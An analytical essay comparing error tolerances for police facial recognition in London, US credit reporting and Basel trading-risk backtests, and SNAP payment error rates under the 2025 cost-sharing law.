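The College says the number of false alerts should be at most 0.1 per cent of the number of people who pass the camera. The Met's latest annual results cover September 2024 to September 2025, when the force scanned more than three million faces and recorded ten false alerts, a rate of 0.0003 per cent. Officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). They arrested nobody because of a false alert. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, reported 2,077 alerts in total, so about 0.5 per cent of alerts were false.

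Both ways of counting look good for that year, but they can give very different results. *London's Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people's faces without their consent last week* reports that in early 2020 the Met scanned 8,600 faces at Oxford Circus and got eight alerts, only one of them correct. The seven false alerts were 0.08 per cent of the faces scanned, which is within the limit, but 88 per cent of the alerts. The two figures differ so much because few people in a shopping crowd are wanted.

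| Deployments | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, early 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | 1 in 1,200 | 88% |
| Year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 1 in 300,000 | 0.5% |
| January to mid-October 2026 | about 4.6 million | about 2,900 | 17 | 1 in 270,000 | 0.6% |
| Cricklewood, 3 August 2026 | 3,500 | 6 | 1 | 1 in 3,500 | 17% |

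The 2026 totals are sums of the Met's figures for individual deployments. The Cricklewood deployment had the highest false alert rate per face.

The limit of 1 false alert per 1,000 faces is so loose that the Met could hardly breach it. It would have allowed about 4,600 false alerts in the first nine and a half months of 2026, when the system produced only about 2,900 alerts in total, so the force would have stayed within the limit overall even if every alert had been wrong. In 2020 the limit was close to the rate the system achieved at Oxford Circus. The false alert rate per face is now more than 200 times lower, but the limit has not changed.

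Campaigners prefer to measure false alerts as a share of all alerts rather than of all faces scanned. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, counted 150 false matches among the first 175 that the Met had obtained since 2016, or 86 per cent. A limit on this share would have caught the problem at Oxford Circus, but the share varies widely when there are few alerts. By June 2026 a British Transport Police trial at London stations had scanned more than 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The error rate per face was very low, even though the only alert was wrong. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, put the cost at £320,000 for more than 500,000 faces scanned and no arrests directly from the technology. A camera that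 never raised an alert would have a false alert rate of zero, so the rate per face does not reveal this kind of failure.

Both measures also depend on the police correctly recording which alerts were wrong. Big Brother Watch's observers saw people trigger alerts and walk on without being stopped, and say that the Met sometimes recorded those matches as true without further checks. In the 2026 log, the Met lists about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed, roughly three times the number it lists as false. If all 50 or so were false, the share of wrong alerts would rise from 0.6 to 2.3 per cent, still far below the 2020 level. The log also contains errors. For Uxbridge on 1 October, the Met gives the rate for one false alert among 12,308 faces as 0.00008 per cent, which is a hundred times too low.

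### What the National Physical Laboratory measured

The Met and South Wales Police had the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, test their software, NEC's NeoFace. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the results. Four hundred volunteers each walked past the cameras about ten times, giving the system some 4,000 chances to recognise a known face. They walked among members of the public, estimated at 130,000 or more, at one site in Cardiff and four in London, according to *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition*.

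NPL's results implied about one false alert per 6,000 people at the default threshold of 0.6 with a watchlist of the Met's size. At 0.64 there were no false positives. At 0.58 and 0.56 there were more, and the software wrongly matched black people more often than people of other ethnicities. Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* reports these figures. It also reports that South Wales Police usually used 0.62 and that no law or formal policy required a particular threshold.

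The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* emphasises that some settings produce no statistically significant difference between demographic groups. Big Brother Watch (2023) replied that the study had confirmed significant race and sex biases, which police could reduce but not eliminate through their choice of settings.

A difference can be real without being statistically significant, especially when errors are few. At a threshold of 0.6, the system wrongly flagged people in the test seven times, and all seven were from ethnic minorities. If half the people tested had been from minorities and everyone had been equally likely to be flagged, that would happen by chance once in 128 tests. At 0.64 there were no false positives, so the test could not show whether the remaining errors fall evenly across ethnic groups.

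The Met used a threshold of 0.64 for every deployment it logged in 2026. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on the technology for the Met and nationally, has suggested that police might lower the threshold in an emergency such as an ongoing terrorist attack. That fits the cost rule, since missing an attacker could be disastrous. But a lower threshold would also move the system towards the settings at which black people faced more false matches.

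Eight of the ten people whom the system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were black. The Met called this a "very small sample size" and said that any imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The sample is small, but whether eight of ten is surprising depends on how many of the people scanned were black. Black people made up about 14 per cent of Londoners in the 2021 census. Even if they made up 30 per cent of the people scanned, and the system was equally likely to wrongly flag anyone, eight or more of the ten would be black only about one time in 600. That chance would reach 5 per cent, the conventional threshold for statistical significance, only if about half of the people scanned were black.

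The makeup of the watchlist may contribute as well as the software. People tend to resemble others of their own ethnicity, so if black people are over-represented on the watchlist, black passers-by have more faces to be confused with. Even an algorithm that is equally accurate for all ethnicities could then produce more false alerts for black people.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2026) tested a rival live system, Corsight's Apollo 4, on the images collected in 2022 for the NEC study. Reusing them makes the two products easier to compare, but both tests then share the limits of a sample of 400 volunteers. NPL also examined the software that police use to search a national image database after a crime. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID*, an official summary, reports bias in that software. Police leaders said they were confident that training and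 working practices protect the public from it, but the government asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

### *Bridges* and the missing statute

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident supported by the campaign group Liberty, brought the leading court case against South Wales Police, arguing that its use of live facial recognition breached his privacy and the laws on data protection and equality. The High Court ruled for the police in September 2019 (Thompson, 2020, *MPS warned operational use of LFR could fall outside legal framework*). In August 2020 the Court of Appeal found the force's use unlawful because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to deploy the cameras, the force's data protection assessment was deficient, and the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

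On equality, the court required police forces to investigate possible bias rather than simply rely on a manufacturer that keeps its data secret. It did not find that the software was biased, and it set no maximum error rate. It also rejected Bridges's argument that the intrusion on him was disproportionate to the benefits.

After the judgment, the College of Policing told forces to choose thresholds that kept the false alert rate at an "acceptable level". Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* quotes that guidance, along with complaints that the police were regulating themselves and that no Act of Parliament mentioned facial recognition.

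The government opened a consultation on a legal framework in December 2025 and published its response on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises new safeguards and an independent watchdog for police use of such technologies. A Police Reform Bill would put the framework into law in England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, the current overseer, supported the plan but wanted lawmakers to define the safeguards. A watchdog could make the published error rates more credible by auditing how officers classify alerts.

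### Would perfect accuracy settle the argument?

The Met defends live facial recognition by citing its results as well as its accuracy. Its deployments led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, and more than a quarter of those arrested were involved in violence against women and girls. It reports that 85 per cent of Londoners support the technology. In one case, cameras in Lewisham identified a registered sex offender, and officers found that he was hiding his browsing history in breach of a court order. He received a 20-month sentence.

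Big Brother Watch objects in *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* that the cameras treat millions of innocent people as suspects and that most of the people they flag are not wanted for arrest. The second point is consistent with the Met's figures of 962 arrests from 2,077 alerts, or 46 per cent. But the Met puts some people on its watchlist to check that they are complying with court conditions, so an alert without an arrest may still be correct.

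False alerts can also do more harm than the annual report's brief conversations suggest. SW Londoner reported that officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a mistaken match, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. He brought a legal challenge. A limit on the number of false alerts does not stop officers from trusting the software over identity documents.

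More than 99.9 per cent of the people the Met scans trigger no alert. If they object to police checking their faces without suspicion, a lower error rate does not address their objection, and it may lead to more scanning. When the Met published its 2025 results, it also announced more deployments each week. The police have to answer the objection to scanning without suspicion with the benefits of the arrests, the prompt deletion of data and legal limits on where and why they scan.

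Where police use the cameras also affects who bears the errors. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, found that over half of the Met's deployments in 2024 were in areas with above-average black populations. She calls for a halt to the expansion in the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026). The 2026 log records 30 deployments at North End in Croydon and two outside Richmond station. At that year's average false alert rate, someone who walked past once during every Croydon deployment had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of a false alert, fifteen times the risk of someone who did the same in Richmond.

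## Credit reports, credit scores and bank risk models

A false alert from a police camera usually delays a passer-by for a few minutes, but a mistake about someone's finances can mean they are refused a loan, a flat or a job. A credit file may contain a wrong fact, such as a stranger's unpaid debt. A credit score may mark someone who would have repaid as a likely defaulter, even if every fact in the file is right. A bank's own risk model may also understate how much the bank could lose.

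US law requires credit agencies to take reasonable steps to prevent factual errors and lets consumers dispute them, but it sets no maximum rate of wrong predictions from credit scores. Regulators have agreed on a numerical test, with a penalty for failing it, only for the models banks use to measure trading risk.

### Wrong facts in a credit file

Three nationwide agencies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, compile credit files from information that lenders, debt collectors and courts supply. In 1970, Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act to govern such agencies. The act's accuracy duty, in the U.S. Code's *Compliance procedures*, requires an agency to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" whenever it prepares a report. Because the duty applies to the procedures, an agency can issue a wrong report without breaching it.

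The Act relies heavily on consumers to find the errors. A lender or employer who turns someone down because of a credit report must tell them that they can get a free copy and dispute any mistakes, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, has explained. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* sets out what happens next:

1. Within five business days, the agency notifies whoever supplied the disputed item and passes on the consumer's evidence.
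2. The agency investigates free of charge within 30 days, or up to 45 if the consumer sends more relevant information in the meantime. It can stop early if it reasonably judges the dispute frivolous.
3. It corrects or deletes the item if it finds it wrong or incomplete, or cannot verify it.
4. It may restore a deleted item only if the supplier certifies that the item is complete and accurate, and it must then tell the consumer.

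The third step favours the consumer, because the agency must delete even a real debt if nobody can verify it. But the agency usually checks a disputed item with the company that supplied it, so the answer it relies on may come from whoever made the mistake. Consumers complain that agencies simply accept the supplier's word. A consumer who loses a dispute can add a short statement to the file, and the agency may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps the consumer write it.

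### How many files are wrong

Congress told the FTC to find out how accurate credit reports were. The main study, which the FTC completed in 2012, had 1,001 participants whose demographics and credit scores matched those of the general public. Each participant reviewed their credit reports with a study associate (2,968 reports in total) and disputed possible errors through the ordinary legal process. Fair Isaac, the company that develops FICO credit scores, rescored the reports, and the researchers compared reports and scores before and after the disputes.

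| Finding | Share of consumers |
|---|---|
| Identified an error that might affect their score | 26% |
| Had an error that an agency corrected after a dispute | about 20% |
| Saw their score change after corrections | just over 10% |
| Had an error that could make loans or insurance dearer | 5% |
| Had a score change of more than 100 points | 0.4% |

The 26 per cent figure, from Hunton's *FTC study reports on inaccuracies in consumer credit reports*, includes items that consumers wrongly believed to be errors. The 20 per cent figure excludes those, but also excludes real errors that an agency refused to correct. The 5 per cent figure is the most relevant to a tolerance limit based on harm. It represents about 50 people in the sample, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 6 per cent. In a population of 100 million, it would mean five million people.

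The error rate depends on the denominator, as it does for facial recognition. About 7 per cent of reports were wrong if each of the 200 or so people with a corrected error had it on only one report, and about 20 per cent if they all had errors on all three. An agency would prefer to quote the share of reports, but a borrower cannot choose which report a lender will read.

The study was also better at finding errors that hurt consumers than errors that helped them. Few people would dispute a report for omitting a debt they had failed to pay. Lenders bear the cost of those omissions, at least at first.

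In a follow-up published in 2015, the FTC surveyed 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved. Of these, 37 now accepted that the original information was correct, and 84 still believed that at least some of it was wrong. Half of the 84 planned to drop their disputes. The first study's 26 per cent therefore included some mistakes by consumers, and its 20 per cent probably missed some errors by agencies. The researchers also found two cases in which deleted negative items had reappeared, about 1 per cent of the consumers whose reports had changed.

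### Millions of complaints

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from about 350,000 in 2019, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). About 5.8 million of them, or 88 per cent, concerned credit reports and similar files such as background checks. The most common issue was incorrect information, and monthly complaints about it were 249 per cent higher than the average for the previous two years.

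A consumer can complain about up to four companies in one submission, so a single wrong debt may produce four complaints. The CFPB also attributes the growth in complaints to credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI agents. Some of these complaints dispute accurate information in the hope of raising a score. The growth therefore does not mean that credit files became three and a half times worse.

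The companies' responses don't provide a reliable error rate either. They closed 40 per cent of credit reporting complaints with non-monetary relief, such as correcting a file, and 51 per cent with only an explanation. But the CFPB later found that companies had defined non-monetary relief differently. The three big agencies reported such relief in 2.1 million cases in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. This suggests that the large volume of complaints included many genuine errors, but it doesn't show how many.

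Consumers and the agencies often disagree about whether a dispute has already taken place. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), which covers complaints from January 2024 to June 2025, about 90 per cent of consumers said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the agency. Experian's records showed a similar share, but Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in only about 37 per cent of cases and TransUnion in about 30 per cent. Faulty memory among consumers is unlikely to explain such a large gap between agencies.

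On 24 June, the CFPB said it could not treat the complaint data as a reliable reflection of the market, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026). It had added a notice telling consumers to dispute errors with the credit reporting agencies first. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center called this an apparent attempt to stifle complaints and said the law creating the CFPB contains no such requirement, in comments reported by Americans for Financial Reform. The CFPB is right that complaints do not measure accuracy, but they help outsiders spot problems. By September the bureau was moving to stop publishing complaints in consumers' own words, according to ProPublica's *Dispatches* (2026).

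### Wrong predictions by credit scores

A prediction based on an accurate file can still turn out badly. If a score implies a 10 per cent chance of default and the borrower repays, the score was not necessarily wrong, since nine in ten such borrowers should repay. Testing the score requires a group of borrowers. Among 1,000 with that score, about 100 should default. The dispute process covers items of information in a file, so it gives little help to someone whose file is accurate but whose score underrates them.

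The closest thing to an accuracy test for credit scores is in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending. Lenders may not score applicants on race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, and they may use age only in a system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" (Federal Reserve, 2010).

To meet that test, defined in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a lender must build the system on data comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period. The system must serve the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing bad debts. The lender must validate it by accepted statistical methods, recheck it periodically, and adjust it if its predictions get worse. Regulation B does not specify how well a score must predict or how many good borrowers it may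 reject.

The test also applies less widely than its wording suggests. BankersOnline's *Credit scoring systems under Reg B* points out that it exists only to decide whether a system may consider age, so a lender can lawfully use a score that ignores age and fails the test. For mortgages, another part of the Code of Federal Regulations also sets up a process for validating the scores that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored mortgage buyers, require from lenders.

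### Whose costs set the cut-off?

The lender chooses the score below which it refuses applicants, and it has good reason to choose the most profitable one. Suppose a loan earns the lender $600 if the borrower repays and loses it $6,000 if the borrower defaults. By the cost rule, the lender should refuse anyone whose probability of default is above

600 / (600 + 6,000) ≈ 9.1%.

If 1,000 applicants each have a 10 per cent chance of default, the lender refuses them all, although 900 would have repaid. It gives up $540,000 in profit on the 900 but avoids $600,000 in losses on the other 100, so it is $60,000 better off.

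That calculation leaves out the harm to applicants. If each of the 900 reliable borrowers loses $200 by being refused, perhaps because they turn to a more expensive lender, they lose $180,000 in total, three times what the lender gains. Adding the $200 to the cost of a wrongful refusal would raise the cut-off to 800 / 6,800, or about 11.8 per cent, and all 1,000 applicants would get loans. Defaults also hurt borrowers, which argues for a lower cut-off. A public authority would have to weigh both harms, which the lender can ignore, but it would not necessarily be more lenient.

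The lender can also charge more instead of rejecting applicants. If it raised its profit on each repaid loan from $600 to $667, it would break even on the same group, with the profit from the 900 borrowers who repay covering the losses on the 100 who don't.

Wrongful refusals cost the lender little, and they are also hard to count. A bank sees every default on the loans it makes, but it seldom learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. If it checks its score only against its own borrowers, it may keep rejecting good applicants without seeing any error in its data.

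### Looser rules in 2026

The European AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use, but US regulators loosened their rules in 2026. Before that, a lender could be liable under the doctrine of disparate impact for a neutral-looking policy that disproportionately excluded one group, unless the policy met a legitimate business need that a less harmful policy could not reasonably meet. Regulators could therefore challenge a score that led to wrongful refusals mainly among, say, black applicants, even if the score never used race.

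In April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule removing the disparate-impact doctrine from Regulation B. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, effective 21 July. The bureau argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act never authorised disparate-impact claims. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may disagree. Deliberate discrimination remains illegal, but a lender can produce very unequal error rates without intending to.

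Bank supervisors also replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other federal agencies, banks should test a model before use, compare its output with actual outcomes and have independent experts challenge it. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

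The guidance leaves each bank to set its own performance thresholds. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" and gives financial losses, misstated accounts and poor business decisions as examples. By this definition, refusing 900 people who would have repaid is a model risk only if the bank cares about the lost business.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, so each bank has to decide how to control them. The supervisors plan to ask for information about such models, according to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026). They also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining banks' credit scoring models, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports.

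### The Basel traffic-light test

Regulators are much more exact about the models banks use to measure trading risk. A bank must hold capital to absorb losses, and if its own model determines how much, it has an incentive to use a model that understates the risk. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international standards for national authorities to adopt, therefore requires banks to compare the model's estimates with each day's actual results.

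The model estimates the 99 per cent value-at-risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 per cent of trading days. If the estimate is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million, the day counts as an exception. Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate model should produce 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions on average. Some exceptions are therefore expected, but too many suggest that the model is wrong.

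Chance makes the count vary. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions from an accurate model is

C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For no exceptions this gives 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1 per cent. The probabilities for zero to four exceptions add up to 89.2 per cent, so an accurate model has five or more in 10.8 per cent of years.

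The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* divides the results into green, amber (long known as yellow) and red zones. The probabilities below come from the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. "Coverage" is the share of days on which losses actually stay within the model's estimate, and it should be 99 per cent.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Chance at 99% coverage (accurate) | Chance at 98% coverage | Chance at 97% coverage |
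|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A bank with an accurate model has about a two-in-three chance of leaving the green zone at least once in ten separate years. If a model has only 98 per cent coverage, losses exceed its estimate twice as often as they should, but the bank still has a 44 per cent chance of a green result in any one year. Even a year without exceptions proves little, because by the rule of three the true exception rate could be as high as 3/250, or 1.2 per cent.

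The Committee rejected a single pass mark because, with only 250 observations, no cut-off can make both wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances rare. If supervisors failed every model with at least one exception, they would reject 91.9 per cent of accurate models. If they failed only models with seven or more, they would reject just 1.4 per cent of accurate models but accept 37.5 per cent of inaccurate models with 97 per cent coverage. When the evidence is ambiguous, a model falls in the amber zone, where supervisors raise the capital charge and the bank can offer more information about the model.

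The multiplier applies to the amount of risk the bank's model calculates, so $100 million of calculated risk requires $150 million of capital in the green zone, leaving aside other add-ons. Five exceptions raise the requirement to $170 million, and each further exception raises it again, to $176 million, $183 million, $188 million and $192 million. At ten exceptions it reaches $200 million, a third more than in the green zone, and the supervisor may forbid the bank to use the model.

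The Committee based the size of these steps on the increase needed to restore 99 per cent coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest coverage of 98 per cent. If daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution, the estimate has to rise by about 13 per cent to restore 99 per cent coverage, which is how much the first step adds. The Committee also took into account that very large losses may be more common than a normal distribution implies, which would require a bigger increase.

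Other rules make exceptions harder to hide. A bank must count them twice, once using its actual results and once using the gains or losses it would have had if its positions had not changed since the previous evening, and the higher count applies. Fees do not count as trading gains, because steady fee income could mask losses. A day with missing data generally counts as an exception, and the bank must explain each exception in writing. An individual trading desk with more than 12 exceptions of its own in a year must calculate its capital with the regulator's standard formula.

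A bank could avoid exceptions by making its model overly cautious, but a higher estimate of risk also tends to raise its capital requirement. The bank is therefore penalized for errors in both directions, unlike a lender whose score rejects too many reliable borrowers. A weakness of the test is that it ignores the size of each exception. If the estimate is $10 million, a loss of $11 million and a loss of $100 million each count as one exception. The probabilities in the table also assume that exceptions occur independently, but exceptions tend to cluster in a financial crisis.

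## Welfare payments: a statutory limit on error

In 2025, the US Congress tied billions of dollars to error rates in the country's largest food assistance programme, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly known as food stamps. The Basel Committee worked out how often an accurate model would fail by chance before it set the penalties for banks, but Congress made no such allowance. SNAP had a caseload of 22.2 million households in fiscal year 2023. States decide who qualifies and how much each household gets, and until now the federal government has paid for all the benefits. Under the new law, a state with an error rate of 6 per cent or more must pay part of the benefits, in most cases from October 2027.

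### Counting wrong payments

Typically, a caseworker enters the applicant's income, household and expenses, and the state's eligibility system applies the rules and calculates the benefit. An official from Franklin County, Ohio, said at a roundtable covered by Agri-Pulse that more manual entries would inevitably bring more errors. The official SNAP error rate combines mistakes by applicants, caseworkers and software, so a state can't tell from the rate alone whether to fix its software or hire more staff.

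The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees the quality control system that produces the rate. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, describe how it works:

1. Each state draws a random sample of households that receive SNAP, month by month. Its quality control staff reinterview them and check each payment, which takes about nine hours per case.
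2. Federal reviewers re-examine about a third of those cases.
3. The reviewers disregard any error at or below a dollar threshold, which was $58 in fiscal 2026.
4. USDA adds up the remaining overpayments and underpayments and divides the sum by the total benefits paid.

Suppose ten households receive $2,090 between them. The state has overpaid one by $100, underpaid another by $60 and overpaid a third by $50. The $50 error falls below the threshold, so the error rate is 160 / 2,090, or 7.7 per cent. If the threshold were $40, the rate would be 10 per cent. The rate adds underpayments to overpayments, so it exceeds the net loss to taxpayers, which is $90, or 4.3 per cent.

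USDA lists the threshold as $5 until 1999, $25 for most of the following decade, $50 in 2012 and $37 in 2014, so the same payments would have produced different error rates in different years. The lowest national rate on record at the time, 3.2 per cent in 2013, was measured with the $50 threshold. Simpler rules also lower the rate. *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, cites a USDA study in which the rate fell after states asked households to report fewer changes.

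The error rate includes the whole benefit paid to an ineligible family but leaves out wrongful refusals of eligible families. USDA checks a sample of refusals separately, but the results don't affect the share of benefits a state owes. A state that is unsure about an applicant can therefore protect its error rate by refusing the application.

### New Jersey's bill

The national error rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62 per cent, or $10.1 billion in wrong payments (USDA 2026). Overpayments made up 9.28 percentage points of the rate. State rates ranged from 2.47 per cent in South Dakota to 23.15 per cent in Alaska, and nine states were below 6 per cent (Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*).

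The Food and Nutrition Act already used 6 per cent as the standard for state error rates before Congress adopted it as a limit in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025. An older penalty, still in force, is based on a comparison with the national rate. USDA can fine a state only if, for two years running, even the lower end of the confidence interval for its error rate is above 105 per cent of the national rate. The 2025 law adds an absolute standard and applies it to the state's estimated rate rather than the lower end of the interval.

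New Jersey's error rate was 6.86 per cent in fiscal 2025, so it would pay 5 per cent of the cost of its benefits. The Center, a progressive think tank, estimates the bill at roughly $100 million for fiscal 2028, which implies benefits of about $2 billion a year. On that basis, the steps would be as follows.

| Error rate | State's share of benefits | New Jersey's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | nothing |
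| 6–7.99% | 5% | $100 million |
| 8–9.99% | 10% | $200 million |
| 10–13.32% | 15% | $300 million |
| 13.33% or more | 0% at first, then 15% | nothing at first, then $300 million |

The bill is far out of proportion to the errors. New Jersey's error rate of 6.86 per cent amounts to about $137 million in wrong payments. If the state had eliminated about $18 million of these, its rate would have fallen below 6 per cent and it would have saved the entire $100 million. At an error rate of 10 per cent, it would owe $300 million for $200 million of wrong payments.

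The last row of the table comes from a late Senate amendment. According to Ballotpedia's *Implementation of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program provisions*, a state can delay paying if its error rate multiplied by 1.5 exceeds 20 per cent, which means a rate above about 13.3 per cent. A qualifying rate in fiscal 2025 delays the first payment to fiscal 2029, and one in fiscal 2026 delays it to fiscal 2030. New Jersey's rate was above that threshold in 2024, at 14.33 per cent, but the state then reduced its rate more than any other state and no longer qualified for the delay.

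In fiscal 2028, the first year, a state can choose whether its payment is based on its 2025 or 2026 error rate. After that, the payment depends on the error rate from three years earlier. At 2025 error rates, 35 states would pay about $9 billion in the first year.

Higham (2026) reports in *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* that leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees unveiled a farm bill on 6 December 2026 that would delay cost sharing until fiscal 2030. The bill is not yet law. Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, had urged Congress not to let states with high error rates keep billing federal taxpayers for their mistakes. Rachidi (2026), in *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach*, argues that the debate has overlooked the low-income households whom wrong payments affect most. That is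 a fair point about families who receive too little or have to repay money the state gave them by mistake. But families wrongly refused benefits lose everything they were due, and the law gives states no reason to look for them.

The Center says some states have already tried to reduce errors partly by making SNAP harder to get. Participation has fallen by more than 4.5 million people since the law passed. The law also tightened eligibility rules, so the total does not show how many of them lost benefits because of the pressure on error rates.

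### Billing by lottery

A state's official rate is an estimate from a small sample. In fiscal 2023 federal reviewers examined between 155 cases (Delaware) and 428 (Wisconsin) per state. The average standard error was 1.1 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval about 4.4 points wide, more than twice the 2-point width of the middle steps in the law. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculated what would happen if USDA redrew each state's 2023 sample. Illinois, with an estimated rate of 9.91 per cent, would have a 51 per cent chance of owing 10 per cent of its benefits and a 46 per cent chance of owing 15 per cent. California was close to the 13.33 per cent line, so it would have nearly even odds of owing nothing or about $2 billion.

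A state with a true error rate of 5 per cent, which is within the limit, and an average standard error would be billed nearly one year in five. Congress could prevent most of these undeserved bills by charging a state only when the lower end of its confidence interval is above 6 per cent, much as the older penalty does, but a state with a true rate of 7 per cent would then avoid a bill about five years in six. Larger samples would reduce both kinds of mistake but cost more. Narrowing the typical interval to one percentage point would take about 19 times as many reviews, and Bauer and Schanzenbach put the cost of the present ones at about $100 million a year.

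They conclude that year-to-year changes in a state's rate are more likely to reflect luck than better administration, and that Congress should repeal cost sharing. The first claim is too strong for some states. New Jersey's rate fell by more than 7 percentage points in a year, and sampling error of the usual size would almost never produce a drop that large.

### How states lowered their reported rates

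In addition to random error, SNAP's error rates in the 2010s had a bias in the states' favour, because the states did the first round of checking and stood to gain from low rates.

In September 2015 the USDA Office of Inspector General reported that consultants or review committees had weakened quality control in all eight states it visited. Consultants trained reviewers of sampled cases to keep investigating any error until they had tried every way of shrinking it. One reviewer found that a household's income was too high for its benefit, then helped the household find prescription costs to offset the difference. Another looked at extra pay cheques to bring down a household's average income, which cut the error from $91 to $74. One state sent 53 error cases to a committee, which reduced or removed the errors in 16 of them, and the state's reported error rate fell from 3.45 to 2.91 per cent.

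These reviewers did extra checks only on cases in which they had found an error. A first review will miss some errors and flag some correct payments. Rechecking only the flagged cases clears the false alarms but leaves the missed errors undetected, so the reported error rate can only go down.

Seven of the states hired consultants, and their reported error rates then fell by an average of 55 per cent. Wisconsin's dropped from 7.38 to 1.11 per cent. The USDA agency in charge of SNAP objected that the auditors had not documented other possible causes. A state is also likely to hire consultants after an unlucky year, so its rate might have fallen somewhat anyway. But the auditors found no evidence that training or better eligibility systems explained the sudden falls, and in some states they had notes showing reviewers trying to remove particular errors.

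Since 2004, USDA had paid states more than $220 million in bonuses for low or improving error rates and imposed almost $27 million in penalties. Officials in two states said they needed consultants to keep up with states that already used them. One state's SNAP director called the bias an inevitable result of competing for bonuses. A National Academy panel had already pointed out the conflict of interest in 1987 and recommended that federal staff do all the reviews.

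Federal reviewers re-examined some of the cases, but states could influence what they saw. In 2017 Wisconsin admitted to leaving verifying information out of documents it made available to USDA, according to the Justice Department's *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million*. It also admitted to asking recipients leading questions and discouraging them from cooperating, so that it could drop error cases from the sample.

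USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates* reports that the department found data problems in 42 of 53 state agencies and could not calculate a national rate for fiscal 2015. The department published no rate for 2016 either. The 2017 rate was 6.3 per cent, up from 3.66 per cent in 2014, although the dollar threshold for counting an error had risen by only a dollar. Part of that increase was probably error that states had previously concealed.

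The Justice Department pursued the states under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money obtained through false statements. Florida paid $17.5 million and gave up another $14.7 million in bonuses it had not yet received, according to the department's *Florida Department of Children and Families Agrees to Pay $17.5 Million*. By the ninth settlement, the government had recovered over $67 million from eight states and the consultant Julie Osnes, according to *Tennessee Department of Human Services Agrees to Pay $6.8 Million*, also from the department. Tennessee and Florida settled without a finding of liability.

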